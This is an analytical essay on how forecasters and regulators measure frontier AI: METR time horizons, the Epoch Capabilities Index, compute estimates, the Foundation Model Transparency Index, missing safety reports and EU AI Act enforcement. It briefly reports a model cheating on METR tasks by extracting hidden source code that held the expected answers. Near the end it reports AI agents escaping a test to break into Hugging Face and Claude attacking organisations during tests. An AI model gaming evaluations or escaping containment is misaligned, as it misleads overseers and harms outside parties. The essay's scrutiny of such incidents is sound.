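The interval is so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its collection in January, it had 228 tasks, but only 31 took humans eight hours or longer, and none took more than about 30 hours. To measure a model's limit, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

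METR's estimates also depend on its choice of statistical method. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting an error that had flattened the curves of recent models and so inflated their horizons. It then tested other reasonable choices. Counting Claude Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved the model's results. The model's few failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, which pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks.

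Removing the tasks that METR had published reduced the estimate to about 7 hours. One possible explanation was that Anthropic had trained on those tasks, but when METR asked, Anthropic said it had not. METR thought the most likely cause was that a few tasks had a large effect on the result. METR could not check Anthropic's answer against the training data, so the measure still partly depends on trusting the developer.

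Despite the uncertainty, the results changed some forecasters' minds. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take that exact figure literally, but considered the January forecast much too conservative.

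Longer tasks would make the measurements more precise, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can spare a month. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It also had not published a time horizon for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, partly because each evaluation takes at least a week or two.

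Cheating also makes a model's abilities harder to estimate. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. OpenAI had given METR the model's raw reasoning for this evaluation, which can help an evaluator recognise cheating.

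The time horizon is based mostly on self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. Most jobs involve dealing with colleagues, working out what needs doing and producing results that are harder to judge. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the overall quality of the work.

METR added longer, more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that abilities useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were still weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

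The same month, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argued that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what models can do in real research. It cited new data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, which showed much shorter task lengths. It used little or no data from Anthropic, which had published less. The criticism is plausible and fits METR's own results on messy tasks, but it relies on data from the labs, which outsiders need to find out how well their tests predict real work.

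### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. A single benchmark is useful only for a few years, because weak models fail nearly every question and strong models eventually answer nearly all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to connect old benchmarks to new ones. It assumes that each model has a single level of capability, m, and that its score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

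score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(m − d)))

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer program finds the values of m, d and a that best fit all the known scores. If one model has taken only an easy benchmark and another only a hard one, their scores aren't directly comparable, but results from any models that have taken both show how much harder the second benchmark is.

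Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and puts the index's coverage at 264 models, more than METR has measured. Epoch AI can add a model using published scores, without knowing how its developer trained it. The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130, GPT-5 at 150, and no maximum, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Epoch AI developed the method with researchers at Google DeepMind, which also funded the work. That funding is a potential conflict of interest, though Epoch AI publishes the data.

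The index helps explain the dispute over pretraining. In Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, higher than any earlier model without reasoning training and about 8 points above the GPT-4o version from three months earlier. But OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model released four weeks before GPT-4.5, scored 141.5. Larger pretraining runs apparently still improved models, but reasoning training was a cheaper way to improve them further.

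Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index. It found no acceleration in the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. In these fields computers can check answers automatically and labs can easily use reinforcement learning, so progress may have been slower elsewhere.

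Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the ECI, with a 90% interval from 153.3 to 156.6. At 14 points a year, that interval spans less than three months of progress, whereas METR's interval for the same model spans about two years. The ECI is more precise partly because it uses many more test results. But its interval does not account for the possibility that the benchmarks measure the wrong things, or that memorised questions raised the scores. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed the ECI's statistical method to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

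A single number also doesn't show how a model's abilities differ. A model that specialises in one field can have a low ECI and still be very capable in that field, which matters if the field is cybersecurity or biology. A model with a high ECI may also not do good work. The same month, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

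Neither the ECI nor the time horizon can show why a model improved. If a score jumps, the lab may have used more compute, found a better algorithm or trained on similar tasks. Forecasters need to know which, because a lab can increase compute only as fast as it can buy chips, while a better algorithm could bring several more improvements quickly. Both measures also miss unreleased models, unless a lab invites outsiders to test them.

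### Data centres, chip sales and company accounts

Forecasters also track the buildings, chips and money behind AI, which are harder for labs to hide than the details of a training run. Satellite images show a data centre's size, its construction progress and how much cooling equipment it has. Analysts can estimate the site's power use from the cooling equipment, and then the number of chips from the power use.

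Epoch AI's database uses a formula that makes this conversion possible. An H100, the Nvidia chip that succeeded the A100, draws 700 watts. The rest of the server raises this by a factor of 1.82, and cooling and other overheads add another 8%:

700 × 1.82 × 1.08 = about 1,376 watts per chip

The 200,000 chips in Josh You's estimate for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would need about 275 megawatts. A site with much less power could not host the run alone, but a lab could connect several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

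By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* included estimates of data centre capacity and chip shipments. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It also estimated that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with total computing power equal to 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

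Financial evidence improved when Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026, because listed American companies have to publish accounts. Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

These figures cover everything a company does with its chips, including answering customers' questions. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so the final training runs used only a small part of the total. An outsider who knew exactly how many chips OpenAI owned could still be wrong about the compute behind its latest model by a factor of ten. But the total limits how large a training run can be, which allowed Josh You to forecast, without knowing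 the company's plans, when OpenAI might attempt a 10²⁷ FLOP run.

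## Transparency scores, missing reports and the growth of safety documents

Forecasters can use only what companies publish or what becomes known in other ways. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to score developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many uses). The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025 (often reported as 40). Much of this rise and fall came from changes in the index itself, but some large labs did disclose less.

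### How the index works

Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the developer discloses the compute used in its final training run. The questions cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself (including its abilities, risks and safeguards) and what happens after release. Two researchers score every question separately, discuss any disagreements and then send the draft scores to the developer, which can dispute them or disclose more.

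For the 2023 edition, the team searched public documents. For the next edition, it asked companies to submit reports addressing every indicator, as *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) explains. Companies may include unpublished information, and the team puts the finished reports online. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies it contacted took part. In 2025, only 7 of 23 did, so the team wrote reports itself for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

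In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports written by companies scored about twice as high as those written by the index team. This may be partly because only companies can supply unpublished facts, but the companies that declined to take part may also have been more secretive.

A company can earn a point without disclosing the relevant information. In 2025, it could do so by stating that it lacked the information and naming whoever held it, or usually by explaining that a contract prevented disclosure. All indicators count equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use as for publishing its training compute. xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest score in 2025, with 14. xAI got one point for naming the owner of its computers, one for reporting tests of its model's abilities, and the other twelve for release documents,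 usage policies and advice to customers. It got none for data, risks or the safeguards built into its model.

IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, and earned every available point for data and compute. Wan and colleagues take the wide spread of scores as evidence that companies disclose as much as they choose to. This is partly convincing, since IBM was able to disclose so much. But IBM put the total cost of one of its models at about $10 million, and its business customers want assurances about what is in the training data. A lab that spends far more on a single training run and sells mainly on being ahead of its competitors has more to lose by publishing its methods.

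The indicators on compute and data matter most for technical disclosure. The table shows the average share of points that companies earned on them.

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 17% | 51% | 26% |
| Data | 20% | 34% | 31% for how companies acquired it, 15% for its size and contents |

Only two of the 13 companies, IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed their training compute in 2025. Nine named their compute provider, which reveals almost nothing about the scale of a training run. OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Mistral earned no compute points. DeepSeek earned 44% of the points, partly for disclosing its hardware and training time. Wan and colleagues concluded from Epoch AI's estimates that the developers of the models with the most training compute disclose the least about it.

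Eight of the 13 companies scored zero for disclosing the size and contents of their training data. No company, not even IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders could not rule out that memorised answers had raised any company's test results.

### How much of the fall was real

Most of the 17-point fall in the index's average between 2024 and 2025 came from a change in which companies were scored. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by about 6 points, from 55.3 to 49.2. The five companies that left had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

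Six companies have been in every edition. Their scores come from Wan and colleagues, except for AI21 Labs' 2024 score, which is based on the 50-point rise that Stanford CRFM (2024) reported.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
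| Average | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

(Wan and colleagues also print 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but those figures do not fit their overall average.)

On this evidence the six companies as a group were more open in 2025 than in 2023, but the whole improvement came from AI21 Labs and Amazon, which started very low. The average score of the other four rose from 44.5 in 2023 to 51.8 in 2024, then fell to 38.3 in 2025. Meta and OpenAI, the most open of the six in 2023, were the least open in 2025.

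The questions also changed in 2025. The team kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, some of them deliberately stricter. A developer could previously earn a point for saying that its model generated text, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A company that published the same amount in both years could therefore have lost points. The rise in 2024 also came from a change in method, because companies could submit unpublished facts for the first time. Those facts added 14.2 points to the average, which would otherwise have been about 44.

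The team also scored some companies on different types of models in the two years. Mistral's score fell 37 points, more than any other company's, but the team had scored an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

The best evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed for earlier models. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the compute provider for GPT-4 but did not name a provider for o3. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP and a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, but it disclosed neither figure for its next model. Wan and colleagues also list Meta, which gave the number of chips for Llama 2 (16,000) but only the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours for Llama 4. Meta's change has little effect on forecasters, because they can estimate compute just as well from chip-hours.

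Disclosure declined at OpenAI and Meta, though probably by less than their scores suggest. The smaller score drops at Google, Anthropic and Amazon could easily have resulted from the harder questions.

Companies increasingly give reasons when they withhold something. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 indicators, saying the information was proprietary. Google was more specific, telling the team that a FLOP figure, combined with parameter counts, architecture and a summary of the data, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. This is a reasonable argument against publishing all of those facts together, but a weaker one against publishing only one of them. Google withheld both compute and parameters.

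Stanford also publishes the AI Index, a broader annual survey that does not use the 100 indicators. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of that survey, reports that the most capable models are now the least transparent. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the models that took the most resources to train. A summary by Fudan University adds that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and made only four fully open source.

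The survey also shows how missing reports can mislead. Frontier labs stopped reporting parameter counts, so the available figures cover only the companies that still do. Those figures have stayed near one trillion for three years, which might suggest that models stopped growing, but training compute, which outsiders can estimate independently, kept rising.

The 2025 edition of the Transparency Index was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it and warned that the criteria had changed.

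### Three releases in spring 2025

In July 2023, Google, Meta, OpenAI and several other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. One, as quoted by Transformer, was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". These reports were to cover safety tests and important limitations, and the commitment applied only to models more powerful than the leading ones at the time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the same three companies and others promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. They also promised to be open about carrying them out, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

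Neither set of commitments required companies to publish parameters, data or training compute, or set a deadline for safety reports or a penalty for missing one. Within three weeks in 2025, Google, Meta and OpenAI each released a major model without a document that outsiders had come to expect.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. The announcement did not contain the word "safety", according to Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the lack of a safety report as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published a model card on 16 April, three weeks after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card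 "meager".

Google's explanation was that the model had not reached general availability. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (Google, 2025) said the company would publish one detailed technical report per model family, once the family reached general availability, and would report on dangerous capabilities separately. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) adds that Google publishes reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage and keeps some safety findings for a separate audit.

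This explanation does not fit the White House commitment well, because it covered public releases and the public could use the model from March. But the commitment did not require a report on launch day, so Google may not have broken its literal terms. Because of the delay, outsiders could not tell for three weeks whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities, let alone what it had found. British lawmakers later questioned Google about the delay, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

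Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April with a model card but no technical report, although it had published one for Llama 2. Stanford HAI notes the missing report but gives no explanation from Meta. Leaving out a technical report did not in itself break the commitments, because they were about safety. Meta's disclosure about risk was the more serious problem. Wan and colleagues counted only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) that tested their flagship model for risks before release and published the results when they released it. Meta was not among them, and it earned no points for the safeguards in Llama 4.

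Llama 4 is an open-weight model, so outsiders could test it without Meta's permission. But Meta could not withdraw the weights if those tests went badly, which made it more important for Meta to publish its own test results at launch.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" (also reported by AllSides, 2025). OpenAI said the GPT-4.1 models beat some of its existing ones on certain tests, particularly in programming. Two days later it released o3, a stronger reasoning model, with a full system card. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is consistent with its decision to publish a card for o3 and with the limited scope of the White House commitment. It also means that OpenAI decides whether a model needs a report that OpenAI itself would have to write.

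A model behind the frontier can have weaker safeguards than the models ahead of it. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT in May, after programmers had been using it for a month, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported some of its safety results. On StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, GPT-4.1 scored 0.23, behind o3 and the small, older GPT-4o-mini. It did much better on jailbreaks collected from people, scoring 0.96.

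Public attention can improve compliance with voluntary promises. The companies had also promised the White House to protect their model weights from theft. According to Wan and colleagues, an earlier review found that 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their security measures, some for the first time because the index team had asked.

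But companies can also rewrite their promises. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a review of the leading developers' safety practices. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that no company scored above a C+ and the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. Some duties to publish have since become law in California and the European Union.

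### Whether safety documents can replace technical ones

A defender of the labs could answer that outsiders now get more useful information, even if they get less of it. A good test might show a biosecurity official whether a model can help someone make a weapon, while a parameter count would not. GPT-3's developers published almost everything about how they built it but tested for few of the capabilities that would now count as dangerous. If safety disclosure has grown while technical disclosure has shrunk, people who worry about danger may be better informed than they were in 2020.

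Scores on particular subjects in the 2023 and 2025 editions of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* support this for some labs. The table gives the percentage of points each company earned. The indicators changed between the two editions, so small differences mean little.

| Company | Risks, 2023 | Risks, 2025 | Safeguards, 2023 | Safeguards, 2025 | Compute, 2023 | Compute, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
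| Anthropic | 29 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 57 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 14 | 0 |
| Google | 29 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 14 | 11 |
| Meta | 57 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 57 | 22 |

Anthropic published far more about risks and safeguards than it had two years earlier, and OpenAI published more about safeguards. Neither disclosed anything about compute. At Google, safety disclosure stayed about the same or declined, and at Meta it fell along with technical disclosure, so the defence works for two of the four companies.

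OpenAI's system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini shows what outsiders gained and lost. Wan and colleagues also used o3 to score OpenAI, so their findings help show what was missing from everything the company published about the model. The next table compares the card with the GPT-3 paper.

| Item | GPT-3 paper (2020) | o3 system card (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
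| Training tokens | 300 billion | Withheld |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | Withheld |
| Training data | Five sources and their shares | Broad categories |
| Loss | Plotted against compute for 14 models | Withheld |
| Post-training | None to describe | Large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, without amounts |
| Test questions in the training data | Measured, with scores recalculated | No measurement |
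| Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | No tests | Tests in all three areas |
| Disinformation | Experiment with human readers | Not one of the main risk categories |
| Safeguards | Brief account of monitoring for misuse | Tests of how well they work |
| Outside help | Unnamed threat analysts | Named outside testers |

Readers could use the GPT-3 paper to forecast how larger models would perform, but could learn little from it about weapons or hacking. The o3 card showed which dangerous abilities OpenAI had looked for, how the model had done and whether its safeguards had held up in tests. OpenAI concluded that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The GPT-3 paper contained no statement about danger as direct as this. But outsiders could not use the o3 card to work out whether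 or when the next model would cross the threshold.

OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5. The model's system card, *GPT-5*, lists which older model each new one succeeds, so readers know which models to compare, but not whether a successor is larger or smaller than the model it replaced. Epoch AI had to estimate even whether GPT-5 used more training compute than GPT-4.5.

Outsiders can check only some safety results. Any customer can run a public jailbreak test on a released model, and independent groups routinely do. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings in ordinary use on one such test, AILuminate, but every model did worse when testers tried to jailbreak it. A developer that published only the ordinary results would have given a misleading impression, and outsiders could have discovered this without its help.

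Tests for the most dangerous abilities are much harder to check. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM had published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests, and no company had done so for its tests of safeguards. Some of this secrecy is justified, because detailed questions about making a pathogen could help an attacker and published questions end up in the training data of later models. Companies could still give the tests to a few approved outsiders, and some labs have gone further and let outsiders review their whole case that a model is safe.

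A developer also has to decide what its results mean. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judged that o3 was below the "High" threshold. Readers of the card could see the scores and the verdict, but had to trust OpenAI on whether the tests were hard enough and whether better prompting would have raised the scores. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that AI companies both do the homework and grade it. OpenAI's testing had already missed a serious fault in a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering to users. Transformer suggested that outside experts might have caught it.

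Companies also have reasons to publish selectively. In the 2025 index, 12 of 13 companies published capability tests, which help sell their models, but only four published risk tests on release. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies report less about risk because disclosing it could expose them to lawsuits. If so, the growth of safety documents depends partly on companies expecting good results, and a missing document is a warning sign.

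Safety tests are clearly better evidence of whether a released model is dangerous than technical facts are. Even an exact parameter count can be misleading, as Chinchilla's would have been. If outsiders had to choose between o3's parameter count and its results on biological tests, they should choose the test results.

Outsiders still need some technical facts to interpret those results, above all what was in the training data. They also need a series of comparable loss or compute figures to estimate how soon a model might cross a danger threshold, because a system card describes one model at one time. Capability indexes are only a partial substitute for those figures.

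Labs can also provide both kinds of disclosure. Dangerous-capability tests take experts weeks to design and run, whereas a company that already knows its training compute could add the figure to a system card in one line. That figure might have been useful in April 2025, when OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so needed no system card. Outsiders could compare the model's test scores with those of other models, but they had no published figure for comparing its training run with the largest ones.

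## What regulators can require and what they have received

When OpenAI decided in April 2025 that GPT-4.1 needed no system card, no law in force required one. Disclosure duties have since taken effect in the European Union and California, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. Several of these duties apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and most frontier labs have stopped publishing how much compute they use for training.

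### Thresholds and twofold errors

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe their training plans, their security, who held the model's weights, and what happened when testers tried to make the model misbehave. They did not have to publish any of it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

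The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold ten times lower than the American one. It presumes that any general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities that match the most advanced models. The Act classes these as models "with systemic risk" and requires their providers, the companies that put them on the market, to test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from hackers. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would exceed the European threshold but reach about a fifth of the American one.

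*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, explains why lawmakers chose a compute threshold. A company can estimate compute before training starts. Compute rises with cost, so the duties fall on the best-funded developers, and a cloud provider could help check it without seeing how the model works. But better algorithms keep producing more capability from the same compute, and reasoning models gain some of their capability from extra computation after training. The study therefore recommends using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than treating it as a fixed level of danger.

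Outsiders can apply a threshold only if their estimates are accurate enough. The table shows what happens if an estimate is wrong by a factor of two.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Half the estimate | Double the estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | Below both lines |
| Hypothetical model | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | Could be either side of 10²⁵ |
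| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁵, but only just at the low end |
| xAI's largest run as of 2025 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ | Could be either side of 10²⁶ |

Outsiders cannot tell whether a model exceeds a compute threshold when the threshold lies within their estimate's margin of error. For the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and a twofold error, they cannot classify models estimated at between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI allows for a 31-fold error in its most speculative estimates, which widens the range to between 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly GPT-3's training compute, and 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 15 times the estimate for GPT-4. Regulators therefore have to get the figure from the company for most closed models.

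The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), tell providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pretraining run begins. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the compute threshold or will cross it. The notice must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. According to PPC Land, these estimates must be accurate to within 30%. A company could therefore estimate 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model that used 1.04 × 10²⁵, and not notify the Commission. Outsiders still face much greater uncertainty about a model's compute.

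Companies also have to count the right operations. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pretraining starts as part of the same model. If a lab uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the Act's extra duties apply. An outsider who knew the parameter and pretraining token counts would get 8 × 10²⁴ from C = 6ND and wrongly conclude that the duties did not apply. Training data written by other models makes the accounting harder. Erben and colleagues propose counting all computation that directly contributes to a released model's parameters, unless a specific exclusion applies.

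To verify a company's figure for training compute, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a calculation from parameters and tokens with one from chips and training time, which is useful only if the regulator has all four numbers. For the same purpose, they suggest protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. They write that among the developers of recent reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute. Because of this secrecy, they based much of their advice on limited data and informal conversations with AI companies' employees.

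The European threshold may also be out of date. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months, far more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues had in mind. Experts and EU governments had asked for a change, but the Commission had not committed to one.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can still argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The guidelines strongly advise providers who do this to send the model's architecture, parameter count, number of training examples, data processing and training techniques. OpenAI's GPT-4 report left out a similar set of details. The provider must keep complying while the Commission decides, and it cannot use its safeguards to support its argument. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission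 can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the provider.

### What Europe collects and what it publishes

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The documentation covers the architecture, parameter count, sources of data, training compute, training time and energy use. In principle, this restores most of the technical disclosure in the GPT-3 paper, but only officials can read it.

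Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the Code, they send the AI Office a framework for managing severe risks and a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta therefore has to show in other ways that it meets its duties under the Act, and xAI has to do so for the duties that chapter doesn't cover.

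The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A forecaster could infer from a model's listing that its compute was probably above 10²⁵ FLOP, but would already expect that of a leading model.

The most detailed information the public gets is a summary of the model's training data. Providers fill in a template that the AI Office issued in July 2025, with sections on public datasets, private datasets, material collected from websites, users' data and data generated by other models. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and people whose personal data may be involved enforce their rights, and it is much less useful for assessing risk. For text, providers choose one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. These ranges are too wide to use for calculating training compute. GPT-3 and Chinchilla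 would both fall in the middle range, though Chinchilla's training data was almost five times as large.

Providers also describe how they removed illegal content and respected website owners' objections to data mining. They do not have to say whether they removed virology papers or test questions, so the summary will rarely help an academic interpret a model's test results.

### Who has published training-data summaries

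The duty to publish these summaries began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the AI Office could not enforce it for another year. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began.

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They then searched among smaller developers and found four, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that did not mention the Act. They used up to 242 checks, weighted by importance, to score each document on transparency, which includes whether it is clear and complete, and on usefulness, which covers whether people can find, understand and act on it.

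| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| SpeakLeash, Bielik v3 | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria AI, Bria 3.2 | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's document omitted whole sections. In response to the template's question about data collected from websites, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

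Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz discussed these results in March 2026 in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. They concluded that if small teams could write acceptable summaries, well-funded labs could too. This is convincing about the effort involved but less convincing about the commercial cost, because open projects such as Apertus have few secrets to protect, and Bria, which uses only licensed data, has little to declare. A good score also does not guarantee a full account of the data. For example, SpeakLeash made Bielik by fine-tuning a Mistral model, and Mistral had not published a summary.

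Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required. Blankvoort and colleagues suspected that companies were using the year without enforcement to disclose as little as possible.

### After enforcement began in August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

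Some of the requests were about safety, including security, outside testing and how companies monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that these requests had gone to developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office about complying. That count excludes companies that were in talks but had not published a summary, so the total number without one may have been higher. The Commission did not name the recipients.

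The requests had legal force, and companies that give incomplete or misleading answers risk a fine. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, says supervision before August was very cooperative. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models.

Reporting of serious incidents has been the hardest test of the system so far. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during the company's tests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said in November that both companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall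 picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, in which case they could not have reported it.

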